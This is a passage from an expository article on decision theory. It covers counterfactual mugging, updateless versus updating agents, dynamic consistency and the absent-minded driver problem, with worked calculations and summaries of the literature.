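A CDT agent's commitment before the scan helps cause what Omega will find, but after the scan the agent regards the forecast as settled. An EDT agent still treats its decision as evidence about the forecast, and changes its mind only when it learns that the forecast no longer matters. A TDT agent would act as in the EDT column, because it treats the forecast as varying with its output as long as heads remains possible.

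Someone designing an agent beforehand would therefore want one that pays. In the comments on his post, Dai explored a rule based on this idea, that the agent should do what its creator would want. The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every possible input, then returns the entry for the input it has received. In the mugging, that entry is "give $100". Another commenter pointed out that the entry depends on the creator's decision theory. If Omega made its prediction before the creator began to write, a creator who follows CDT will regard the prediction as fixed and write "refuse" in the table. Dai accepted this. Considering what a designer would want therefore supports paying in every mugging only if the designer already reasons with logical counterfactuals, or something close to them.

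Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that selects policies can do anything an updating agent does, because it can always choose the policy of acting on its updated beliefs, but an updating agent can't always do what the best policy requires. They conclude that the policy selector does better whenever the two methods lead to different acts. They trace the idea of choosing by overall policy to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994.

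Some situations without a superhuman predictor have the same structure. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game they call equivalent to the mugging. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's scoring rule makes honesty his best strategy. Bob can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

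Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high and say 1, so she will lose a dollar whenever she has a high card. Her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. To keep high cards secret, she must therefore accept a certain loss of 25 cents when she has a low one, in order to lose less in a deal that did not happen.

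Deterrence can work similarly. LessWrong gives the example of someone who has threatened to punish a thief. Once the theft has happened, punishing the thief is irrational under standard game theory because it only adds to her losses. An updateless agent carries out the threat if its willingness to do so keeps thefts rare enough to make up for the losses from occasionally punishing a thief.

### The case against

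The objection to paying is that the agent knows it can no longer get the $10,000. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that the agent should want to be the sort of person who pays, since that sort of person has an even chance of $10,000, and that anyone who wants this has to pay when asked. Another replied that the chance is no longer even, because Omega has already tossed the coin and handing over $100 cannot change the result. An opponent of paying can accept that it would have been wise to become someone who pays and still deny that it is rational to pay now. Causal theorists say the same about a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

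The reply is harder to answer here than in the earlier problems. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay rarely reaches town, so hardly anyone gets the chance to profit from refusing. In the mugging, Omega asks refusers for money exactly as often as it asks payers. With 1,000 agents of each type, a perfect predictor and half the coins landing on each side, the payers gain $4,950,000 in total and the refusers gain nothing. But among the agents whose coin landed tails, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer. Comparing who ends up richer therefore can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree on which agents to count.

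The same difficulty affects Soares and Fallenstein's argument. A policy selector does at least as well on average over everything that might have happened, weighted by the prior. An opponent who evaluates acts by what the agent now knows can accept that result and still refuse to pay. Updateless theorists can answer that this standard gives an agent reason to rewrite itself in advance, which they count as a defect in a theory of rational choice. That is a good reason to design an agent that pays, but it does not show that the refuser is mistaken about the coin or the money. A refuser who cares only about the world it is actually in may not be persuaded.

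A commenter tried to make paying seem natural with a lottery story. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. While you are out, a friend buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several readers would have paid him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that friendship is another reason to pay, and that nobody had said the friend would have kept the winnings if you were someone who wouldn't repay him. Without that condition, the story lacks the link between the two outcomes that distinguishes Omega's offer.

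Higher stakes make the updateless answer harder to accept. With a perfect predictor and utility proportional to money, an updateless agent should pay any sum below $10,000. Commenters imagined Omega asking the agent to commit 15 murders, where an agent willing to do so would have received an enormous benefit had the coin landed the other way. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who seems to receive such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. That objection may be sound, but it doesn't address whether the agent should comply if the request really came from Omega.

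Another objection is that whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior. The same discussion introduced No-mega, a being that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* Omega. Suppose that an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A payer expects (1 − p) × $4,950 and a refuser expects p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent can't use the fact that it met Omega to dismiss No-mega, because that would be updating. One reader who did a similar calculation concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT pays were "incomplete and misleading".

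Defenders of UDT replied that a being who rewards predicted payers is just as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out and leave only Omega's offer. Whether they cancel depends on the agent's prior. UDT's formula can accommodate No-mega without any change, but it recommends paying only if such beings don't outweigh Omega's offer under that prior.

Updateful agents might also pay. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT can reach the same answer as UDT if the agent thinks it might be the copy inside Omega's simulation. Let r be the probability that the agent is a copy Omega is running after the coin landed heads, and suppose the copy wants the original to get the money. Paying then has an expected value of r × $10,000 − (1 − r) × $100, which is positive if r is more than 1/101, or about 1%. Such an agent pays because it doubts that the real coin landed tails. If Omega can predict the agent without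 simulating anyone who might have that doubt, the agent refuses.

UDT's answer relies on a prior that already covers the situation. Demski and Garrabrant describe the theory as doing whatever an earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee every situation. A real agent is much smaller than its environment and sometimes has to think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered, so its prior contains no plan for them. Even when the prior covers the situation, someone has to decide how much knowledge to leave out of it, which is harder when a calculation replaces the coin.

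## When updating makes no difference

Counterfactual mugging is an unusual problem. In what Arbital calls normal problems, an agent that updates on its observation and then picks an act does the same thing as an agent that picks the best policy in advance. This follows from a short derivation, and the two methods can lead to different acts when its assumptions fail.

### Splitting a policy's value

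Suppose an agent will receive exactly one observation x, and will then act. Let π be a policy and π(x) the act it assigns to x. The policy's expected utility is the probability of each observation times the expected utility after it, summed over all the observations:

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x ; π) × EU(x ; π)

Here P(x ; π) is the probability that the agent receives x if it follows π, and EU(x ; π) is its expected utility in those cases. This holds for any policy. In ordinary problems, a simpler form also holds:

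EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) × V(x, π(x))

The probability of x no longer depends on the policy, and V(x, a) is the expected utility of performing act a after observing x. Each act now appears in only one term, so the agent can maximize each term separately. Within a term, P(x) is the same positive number for every act, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The best policy therefore assigns to x an act that maximizes V(x, a). An agent that waits for x, updates and then maximizes expected utility chooses the same act, unless several acts tie.

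For example, a walker checks a barometer before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. The chance of rain is 75% when the barometer is falling and 10% when it is steady.

| Barometer | Probability | Value of carrying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Steady | 0.6 | 8 | 9 |

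A walker who updates carries the umbrella when the barometer is falling and leaves it when the barometer is steady. This policy is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, which makes it the best of the four possible policies. Always carrying the umbrella is worth 8, always leaving it is worth 6.4, and carrying it only when the barometer is steady is worth 5.8.

A walker who follows UDT 1.0 and sees the barometer falling compares 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 with 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and adds the same amount to both for steady days. A walker who updates compares 8 with 2.5 and reaches the same decision.

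### What the simple form assumes

The derivation needs four conditions:

- The agent's policy does not affect the probability of any observation.
- The payoff after an observation depends only on what the agent does there, and not on what it would have done after a different one.
- The agent keeps the same utilities and a single prior, and changes its probabilities only by conditioning that prior on what it observes.
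- The agent never receives the same observation twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

Each condition fails in a familiar kind of problem.

| What fails | Example | Why the methods can disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The policy affects the chance of an observation | Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent boxes | Someone who would refuse to pay rarely reaches town |
| The payoff depends on an act at another observation | Counterfactual mugging | The prize on heads depends on the agent's act on tails |
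| The prior or the utilities change | A dieter who plans to skip dessert | The dieter wants dessert once it arrives |
| An observation recurs unrecognized | The forgetful driver | One choice fixes what the driver does at two exits |

If we read TDT as recomputing the observation, it takes into account how the policy affects that observation. It can then still match the best policy in Parfit's hitchhiker, but not in counterfactual mugging.

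If an observation has probability zero under every policy, its term in the sum is always zero, so the best policy can assign any act to it. An updating agent has no guidance either, because it cannot condition on such an observation. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls this lack of guidance "a major drawback of the standard model". By contrast, with a perfect predictor, seeing a full transparent box has probability zero only for agents who would take both boxes, so the policy affects the chance of the observation.

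### Dai's urn

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai used an urn example to show that his rule can reproduce Bayesian reasoning without an explicit update. A program draws all the balls from an urn of 5 red and 5 white, without replacement. Before each draw, it runs the agent's algorithm S on the list of colors drawn so far, and S returns q, its probability that the next ball is red. The agent scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and any other scores less. The agent wants the highest expected total score.

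To see what S should return when the list contains one red ball, consider all the orders in which the ten balls could come out. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, and all are equally likely. S receives this list only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red. In the rest, its output for the list has no effect on the score. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red in 806,400 and white in 1,008,000. Added up over all the orders, the output q therefore contributes:

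806,400 × log₂ q + 1,008,000 × log₂(1 − q)

This is highest when q = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. A Bayesian who had seen one red ball leave the urn would also answer 4/9, since 4 of the remaining 9 balls are red. When the list is empty, S's output counts in every order, and the best value is 1/2.

The same reasoning works for every list, so the best policy always predicts the share of red among the remaining balls. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls were red, and the first three predictions were 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375. The total score was about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same total, because the probabilities that S assigns to the colors that appear always multiply to 1/252, the chance of any particular sequence.

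The derivation assumed one observation, whereas S acts ten times in each run. The value still splits into separate terms, because each prediction affects only its own score and the growing list ensures that S never receives the same input twice. Without the list, S would have to make the same prediction every time. Its best choice would be 1/2, for a total score of −10.

The result also depends on the predictions not affecting the balls. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, the philosopher Sophie Horowitz (2025) describes a case where beliefs do affect the outcome. She is choosing a pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander, and she likes to make your beliefs come true. If you believe her pet will be red, she buys the red salamander, and if you believe it will be spotted, she buys the spotted one. If you are neutral, she flips a coin.

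Suppose you learn that she bought a salamander. A probability of 1/2 for red would score −1 on Dai's scale, while certainty that it is red would score a perfect 0. If accuracy is the only aim, the best plan is therefore to be certain. Horowitz thinks that 1/2 is the rational belief, and concludes that philosophers should not defend conditionalization by arguing that it is the best plan. The four conditions can all hold in Horowitz's example, because an updating agent that could choose its belief as an act would also choose certainty. The derivation therefore shows that the two methods lead to the same acts. It supports Bayesian predictions only when the predictions don't influence the outcome.

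Horowitz also points out that a plan for some piece of evidence takes effect only when the agent *learns* it, which may not happen every time it is true. If the shop announced salamander sales only when the salamander was red, an agent who heard the announcement would know the color. For the same reason, P(x) in the derivation has to be the probability of receiving the observation x.

### Agreement without the conditions

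The four conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Suppose that in the mugging, Omega offers the agent $100 on tails instead of asking for it. On heads, Omega pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would accept the offer on tails. The payoff on heads still depends on what the agent does on tails, but the updating and updateless agents both accept. The updating agent prefers $100 to nothing, and the updateless agent values the policy of accepting at 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,050.

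Both methods can also recommend refusing. If Omega asks for $100 on tails but pays only $50 on heads, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $50 = −$25. The methods disagree in Nesov's original problem because the gain on heads outweighs the loss on tails.

Even when an agent should not update, it can sometimes find the best policy by comparing single acts. This works if the policy's value is a sum of terms, each depending on one act and counting that act's effects in other branches. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and in each case rewards the agent if it would have paid in the other. The two decisions contribute separately to the policy's value, so UDT 1.0 can make them one at a time without comparing whole policies, as long as it uses the unconditioned prior.

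### Dynamic consistency

Economists and statisticians study the same question under the name "dynamic consistency". An agent is dynamically consistent if, after seeing the data, it still wants to follow the plan that was best in advance. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that an agent that has a single prior and updates by Bayes' rule is known to be dynamically consistent, except possibly on a set of observations with total probability zero.

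The usual argument is by contradiction. Suppose the best plan prescribes an inferior act for some observations with positive probability. Replacing that act with a better one and keeping the rest of the plan would then produce a better plan, which is a contradiction. In Lim and Park's model, the replacement doesn't change the payoffs under other observations, because the data depend only on the state of the world and the payoff depends only on that state and the act performed. In the mugging, replacing "pay" with "refuse" on tails also changes the payoff on heads, so the argument fails.

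*Conservative Updating* (2021) credits Ghirardato with showing in 2002 that, for an agent who maximizes expected utility after every event, Bayesian updating is equivalent to dynamic consistency plus consequentialism. Consequentialism here means that the agent ignores how its options would have turned out in cases it has ruled out. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), any dynamically consistent agent of this type behaves like a Bayesian with a possibly mistaken view of how its signals arise.

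These results assume that payoffs in one case don't depend on actions in another, so they don't settle what to do in counterfactual mugging. In that problem, no agent can both follow the best advance plan and ignore what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

An agent that doesn't have a single prior can also depart from its plan after updating, even without a predictor. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which an agent must guess whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, but it doesn't know how Y is related to a signal it will see before guessing. It judges each option by the worst case. Before seeing the signal, its best plan is to guess 1 whatever the signal is, which has an expected loss of 1/3. After seeing the signal, it considers every probability for Y possible, since the signal might have determined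 Y completely, so it prefers to choose its guess by tossing a coin.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) finds a similar conflict in agents whose beliefs always match their current evidence. Suppose you build a perfect copy of yourself and your surroundings, so that you and the copy have the same experiences and apparent memories. On a common view, you should then become unsure which of the two you are. On Monday, before the copying, you buy a ticket for $0.90 that pays $1 if you went to school. On Saturday, after the copying, you think there is about an even chance that you went to school, because you might be the copy, which never did. You sell the ticket back for $0.60 and lose $0.30 for certain.

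You could have predicted everything you would learn in between. Schwarz argues that you should therefore stay confident that you are the original, even though your current evidence no longer favors it. An agent that lowers its confidence to 50% has updated on its evidence in one sense, but it hasn't conditioned its earlier beliefs on that evidence, which the derivation requires.

Whether updating makes a difference also depends on memory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe the well-known result that, for players who never forget what they knew or did, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. A strategy is time consistent if the player never reaches a point where a different strategy for the rest of the problem would give a higher expected payoff.

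Ordinary forgetting can break this link. The following payoffs fit the pattern of one of their examples. A player sees how a fair coin landed and can stop for $2 or continue. If he continues, he forgets the result and must guess it. A correct guess pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, and a wrong one pays nothing. His best plan is to stop on heads, continue on tails and guess tails, for an average of $3. But when he sees heads, he would rather continue and guess heads, for $3 instead of $2. He can't plan to guess heads only when the coin landed heads, because he will have forgotten the result by the time he guesses.

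*Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) shows that the result holds under A-loss recall, a weaker condition than perfect memory. Whenever a problem violates this condition, the best plan and the time-consistent plan differ under some assignment of payoffs, but they may agree under others.

### Updating while doubting the observation

As in the mugging, an updating agent can sometimes match the best policy if it thinks it might be in a simulation. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) gives a general result of this kind. In her model, the world passes through a series of states, and the agent acts on its current observation without remembering earlier ones. Predictors work by running a copy of the agent, so an agent that sees a full box might be the copy.

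Taylor's agent weights each state that fits its observation by the number of times it expects to be there, which is a version of the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning about one's own location. It then chooses the act with the best causal consequences, holding the rest of its policy fixed. Taylor proved that an optimal policy only ever picks acts that this agent could choose. If a policy sometimes picked a worse act at some observation, shifting a little probability to a better act would change the policy's value by the gain on each visit, summed over the expected visits. Because the SIA weights are based on those expected visits, an act that is better under the weights would raise the policy's value, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

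Some inferior policies also pass. In the coin game with a choice between $10 and $20, always choosing $10 pays half as much as always choosing $20, but it passes because changing either choice alone leaves the agent with nothing.

Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, added a similar proof for EDT in a comment. His version uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which divides the probability of each possible history equally among the points where the agent makes the same observation. The proof requires that the agent's response to an observation can't affect whether it makes that observation at least once, which holds in Taylor's model. The case with transparent boxes fits this model because the simulated copy sees a full box whatever it then decides.

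Dai replied that setting the probabilities of ruled-out histories to zero was "at best useless busywork", and at worst stopped agents with different observations from coordinating. He also noted that Oesterheld's proof split up probabilities only to add them back together. Oesterheld agreed that this step had no mathematical purpose, and said he had included it to get a version of EDT with the usual beliefs about location.

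Demski combined the two results in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). He had previously argued that CDT and EDT agree when one represents decision problems carefully, but his arguments assumed that every act has a positive probability. That assumption fails with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, because outside a simulation the agent never takes both boxes after seeing a full one. Demski's solution was to let the agent doubt whether the box it sees is real. He saw no reason not to apply the same solution to counterfactual mugging.

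The equation in Demski's title is too strong. Dai ranked UDT 1.0 first, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA third by how well they coordinate an agent's choices. CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate even copies that make the same observation. In Dai's variant of the forgetful-driver problem, it permits exiting immediately for a payoff of 1, although continuing would yield 2. EDT with SSA solves that problem but can't coordinate choices across different observations, which Dai thought UDT 1.0 could probably do in some cases. Demski accepted the correction. He says he no longer endorses the direction he advocated in the post, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

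Taylor's proof assumes that predictors run copies of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider agents that think they might be part of a prediction even when nobody runs a simulation. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of being part of the prediction values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

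The approach also applies to problems in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's probability of choosing each act. If that dependence is a suitable polynomial, a finite number of imagined simulations reproduces it exactly. If it is only continuous, simulations can approximate it. If it is differentiable, simulations can give the agent beliefs about its location under which every optimal policy passes the causal test. The approach can fail when the dependence has jumps, for example if a predictor fills the box only when the agent's chance of one-boxing exceeds some threshold. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-location makes CDT consistently compatible with the best policy.

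## September 2009: the absent-minded driver

A month after proposing UDT, Dai applied it to a puzzle that economists had been arguing about since 1997. The decision-maker in the puzzle receives the same observation twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. This violates the last of the four conditions under which updating is harmless. The puzzle has no predictor, and the two decisions are linked only because the decision-maker has a poor memory.

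In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this before he sets off.

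A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. He can do better by tossing a coin at each exit, because the two tosses sometimes come out differently. Let p be his chance of continuing at any exit he reaches.

| What happens | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| He continues, then leaves at the second | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| He passes both | p² | 1 |

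The expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². It is highest at p = 2/3, where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero and the payoff is 4/3. Deciding by a fair coin would give 5/4. Continuing with probability 2/3 is planning-optimal, meaning it is best when judged before the trip begins.

The driver has to toss a coin separately at each exit. A single toss in the bar that settled both choices would give him an expected payoff between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomizing at the moment of choice can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker might face the same situation twice without knowing it.

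### Recalculating at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan once he reaches an exit. This is odd, because he knew he would reach one and his preferences haven't changed.

The conflict is easiest to see if he has no coin. His best plan is then to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. This plan takes him past both exits, so when he sees one, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now appears to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave. But if he is a driver who leaves at exits, he never gets past the first one. He must then be at the first exit, where leaving pays 0, so he should continue.

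A coin doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so at any given exit the chance that it is the first is 3/5. From the first exit, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. The driver therefore calculates:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

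This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5. His original plan gives 8/5. Yet if he used p = 1/3 on every trip, he would average 1 instead of 4/3.

The figure of 3/5 came from his plan to continue with probability 2/3, and he keeps it while considering other values of p. He treats his choice at the earlier exit as settled, but assumes that his new p will apply at any later one. His revised plan leads to another revision, because a driver who expects to use 1/3 has a 3/4 chance of being at the first exit and, by the same calculation, should use 1/2. The revisions settle only at p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar. The economist Bart Lipman described this solution in one of the published responses to the puzzle.

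The driver could instead let the earlier choice vary along with the later one. If he continues with probability p, he passes through an average of 1 + p exits per trip, and exactly one of them is the first. The chance that he is at the first exit is then 1/(1 + p), and his expected payoff becomes:

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

The best p is now about 0.53. Its expected payoff is about 1.67 when calculated at an exit, but only 1.28 when calculated at the bar. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz considered this version in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), though he thought the driver only appeared to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

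### Counting trips and counting visits

A commenter in Dai's discussion found that the calculation leading to 0.53 wrongly counts a trip twice if the driver sees both exits, although he receives only one payoff. Suppose he makes 900 trips with each of two coins, and the results match the probabilities exactly.

| | p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that end at the first exit | 300 | 450 |
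| Trips that end at home | 200 | 225 |
| Trips that end at the motel | 400 | 225 |
| Total payoff | 1,200 | 1,125 |
| Average per trip | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Visits to an exit | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Average per visit, crediting each visit with the whole trip's payoff | 1.60 | 1.67 |

Every trip that pays anything reaches both exits, so adding up payoffs by visit doubles the total for both coins. The driver then divides by the number of visits. The fair coin produces fewer visits, which raises its average per visit even though it earns him less.

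The average per visit is still the right number for some purposes. Aumann, Hart and Perry, three of the economists who responded to the puzzle, gave an example in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997). A passenger on a similar road buys a $30 ticket at each intersection he reaches. Each ticket pays $100 if he ends up at the last destination, which happens on a quarter of trips. A single ticket bought at the start is a bad deal, because it returns only $25 on average. But half of his trips end at the first intersection, where he holds only one ticket, and he always holds two when he wins. His expected gain is:

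1/2 × (−$30) + 1/4 × (−$60) + 1/4 × ($200 − $60) = $5

The passenger collects a separate prize for each intersection he passes. The driver gets home only once, however many exits he sees on the way, so he should maximize the average payoff per trip.

### Holding the other choice fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accepted that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, but denied that this leads to any inconsistency. They reasoned that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there, and knows that he would follow the same reasoning at the other exit.

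To apply the first observation, let b be his chance of continuing at this exit and c his chance of continuing at the other one. The chance that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + c). If he is there, continuing leads to a later choice governed by c, so it is worth 4 − 3c. If he is at the second exit, his choice is worth 4 − 3b. His expected payoff is therefore:

[b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b)] / (1 + c) = [4c + b(4 − 6c)] / (1 + c)

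If c is below 2/3, a higher b is always better, so he should continue for certain. If c is above 2/3, he should leave for certain. Both answers contradict the second observation, that b and c must be equal. At c = 2/3, b drops out of the formula and every choice is worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3. The only stable point is therefore 2/3, which matches the plan he made in the bar.

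In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) called these assumptions plausible but saw no compelling reason to treat them as the only correct ones. Aumann and his co-authors had suggested that only wizardry would let the driver control his action at a later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that he would not change his mind again when he was about to face identical circumstances.

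Others who responded to the puzzle reached 2/3 in different ways. Halpern let the driver revise his plan only the first time he reaches an exit. Gilboa replaced the driver with two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. His game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which a single forgetful driver can't achieve.

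The stable-point method gives no answer when the driver has no coin. If c is 1 he should leave, and if c is 0 he should continue, so neither choice is stable. Always continuing is still the best plan. Aumann and his co-authors did not find this version particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought it showed the paradox in its strongest form.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, adds two objections. The method doesn't rank the other coins, so it can't help a driver who has no coin with the right bias. And if he knows that c is 2/3, he is indifferent between all his options, so it is hard to see how he can be sure that he would choose 2/3 at the other exit. The method would still find a stable point if the first exit paid 1 instead of 0, although Schwarz says it wouldn't. The factor multiplying b becomes (3 − 6c)/(1 + c), which is zero at c = 1/2, and 1/2 is also the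 best plan for those payoffs. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that equilibria of this general kind exist in every finite game, as long as players can randomize.

### Halfers and thirders

Schwarz traces the trouble to how the driver assigns probabilities to his own location. Philosophers call these self-locating credences and usually discuss them through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2 because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake. Thirders say 1/3 because, over many repetitions, a third of her awakenings follow heads. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) describes two decades of heated debate and argues for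 the thirder answer.

The driver is in the same position as Beauty if leaving at the first exit corresponds to heads. When he reaches an exit, there are three possibilities.

| | At the first exit, about to leave | At the first exit, about to continue | At the second exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | (1 − p)/(1 + p) | p/(1 + p) | p/(1 + p) |
| Halfer | 1 − p | p/2 | p/2 |

With a fair coin, the thirder gives each possibility a probability of 1/3, while the halfer gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The earlier calculation uses the thirder's probability, 1/(1 + p).

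A halfer follows the self-sampling assumption and splits the chance of each route between the exits on it. His credence that this trip reaches the second exit at some point is therefore p, the same as in the bar, and a trip that gets that far is worth 4(1 − p) + p on average. His expected payoff at an exit is:

(1 − p) × 0 + p × [4(1 − p) + p] = 4p − 3p²

This is the planner's formula, so the halfer again chooses 2/3 and values every other coin as he did in the bar. A thirder's valuations change during the trip. According to Grove and Halpern, a thirder in the bar who plans to use 2/3 would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse the same offer as soon as he reached an exit.

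The drawback is that the halfer ends up with an odd belief about the coin. At p = 2/3, he gives each of the three possibilities a credence of 1/3. If he then sees a sign showing that he is at the first exit, he rules out the third possibility and gives equal credence to the other two. He now thinks that a coin he has yet to toss has a 1/2 chance of landing on "continue", although he knows that the chance is 2/3.

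Halfer credences also restore the plan only if the driver assumes that his other choice varies with the present one. If he holds the other choice fixed, as Aumann and his co-authors recommend, then he should, by Schwarz's formula, continue for certain when c is below about 0.74 and leave for certain when it is above. No value of c is stable. In a blog post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* (2008), Schwarz found the same result when getting home is worth 1 and everything else 0. A halfer who has decided to toss a coin would then always prefer not to toss it.

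| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| The other choice varies with this one | About 0.53 | 2/3 |
| The driver holds the other choice fixed | 2/3 | No stable answer |

An evidential theorist reasons as in the top row, because if the driver chooses to continue at one exit, that is evidence that he does the same at the other. A causal theorist usually reasons as in the bottom row, because his choice at one exit doesn't cause his choice at the other.

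### Which pairings work in general

The two pairings that give 2/3 also work in other problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for each pairing in any finite problem where a single decision-maker forgets things. In a causal equilibrium, a thirder can't gain by changing what she does on this one occasion. In an evidential equilibrium, a halfer can't gain by changing what she does every time the present situation arises, with her responses to other situations held fixed. Every planning-optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Taylor and Oesterheld proved closely related results about memoryless agents in 2016.

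The driver's figures help explain why causal choice goes with thirding. With the other choice fixed at c, the thirder's expected payoff changes with b at a rate of (4 − 6c)/(1 + c). Multiplying this rate by 1 + c, the average number of visits per trip, gives 4 − 6c, the slope of the planner's formula at p = c. The thirder therefore finds no gain from a one-time change exactly when the planner finds no gain from a very small change to the whole plan. Tewolde and colleagues proved that this holds in general. The causal equilibria are the strategies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum.

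A strategy can satisfy those conditions and still be poor. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the driver three identical exits. Leaving at the third pays 6 and every other outcome pays 0. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and continuing once wouldn't help because he would leave at the second exit and get 0 again. Always leaving is therefore a causal equilibrium. It isn't an evidential one, because a driver who instead flipped a fair coin at every exit would get 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 on average. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which pays 8/9 on average.

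If the decision-maker faces only one kind of situation, as the driver does, the evidential equilibria are exactly the planning-optimal strategies. If she faces several, she can get stuck with a worse strategy under either theory, like the agent that always chooses $10 in the coin game. A similar example in the 2024 paper shows that the loss has no limit, because even if the better pair of choices paid a million, she would have no reason to change just one of them.

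The two kinds of equilibrium coincide when the decision-maker always recognizes a situation that recurs within one run. The theorems also assume that the situations the decision-maker can't tell apart fall into separate groups. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption and finds a case where the strategy that is optimal when planning is no longer optimal when acting.

Evidential choice has a further problem if an act is evidence about decisions in other situations. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a set of bets that an evidential theorist accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The argument works against both halfers and thirders. It requires the theorist's act to be evidence of what she would do with different but "symmetric" information. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such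 evidence by defining evidential equilibria so that changing the response to one situation leaves the responses to all others unchanged.

The three standards also differ in how hard they are to meet. Finding a planning-optimal strategy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm works in every case unless P equals NP. In single-player problems, an algorithm can efficiently find an approximate causal equilibrium if moderate precision is enough. The 2024 paper gives a similar result for evidential equilibria, but only when each situation has a limited number of options. With several players, an evidential equilibrium may not exist.

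### What UDT and TDT do at an exit

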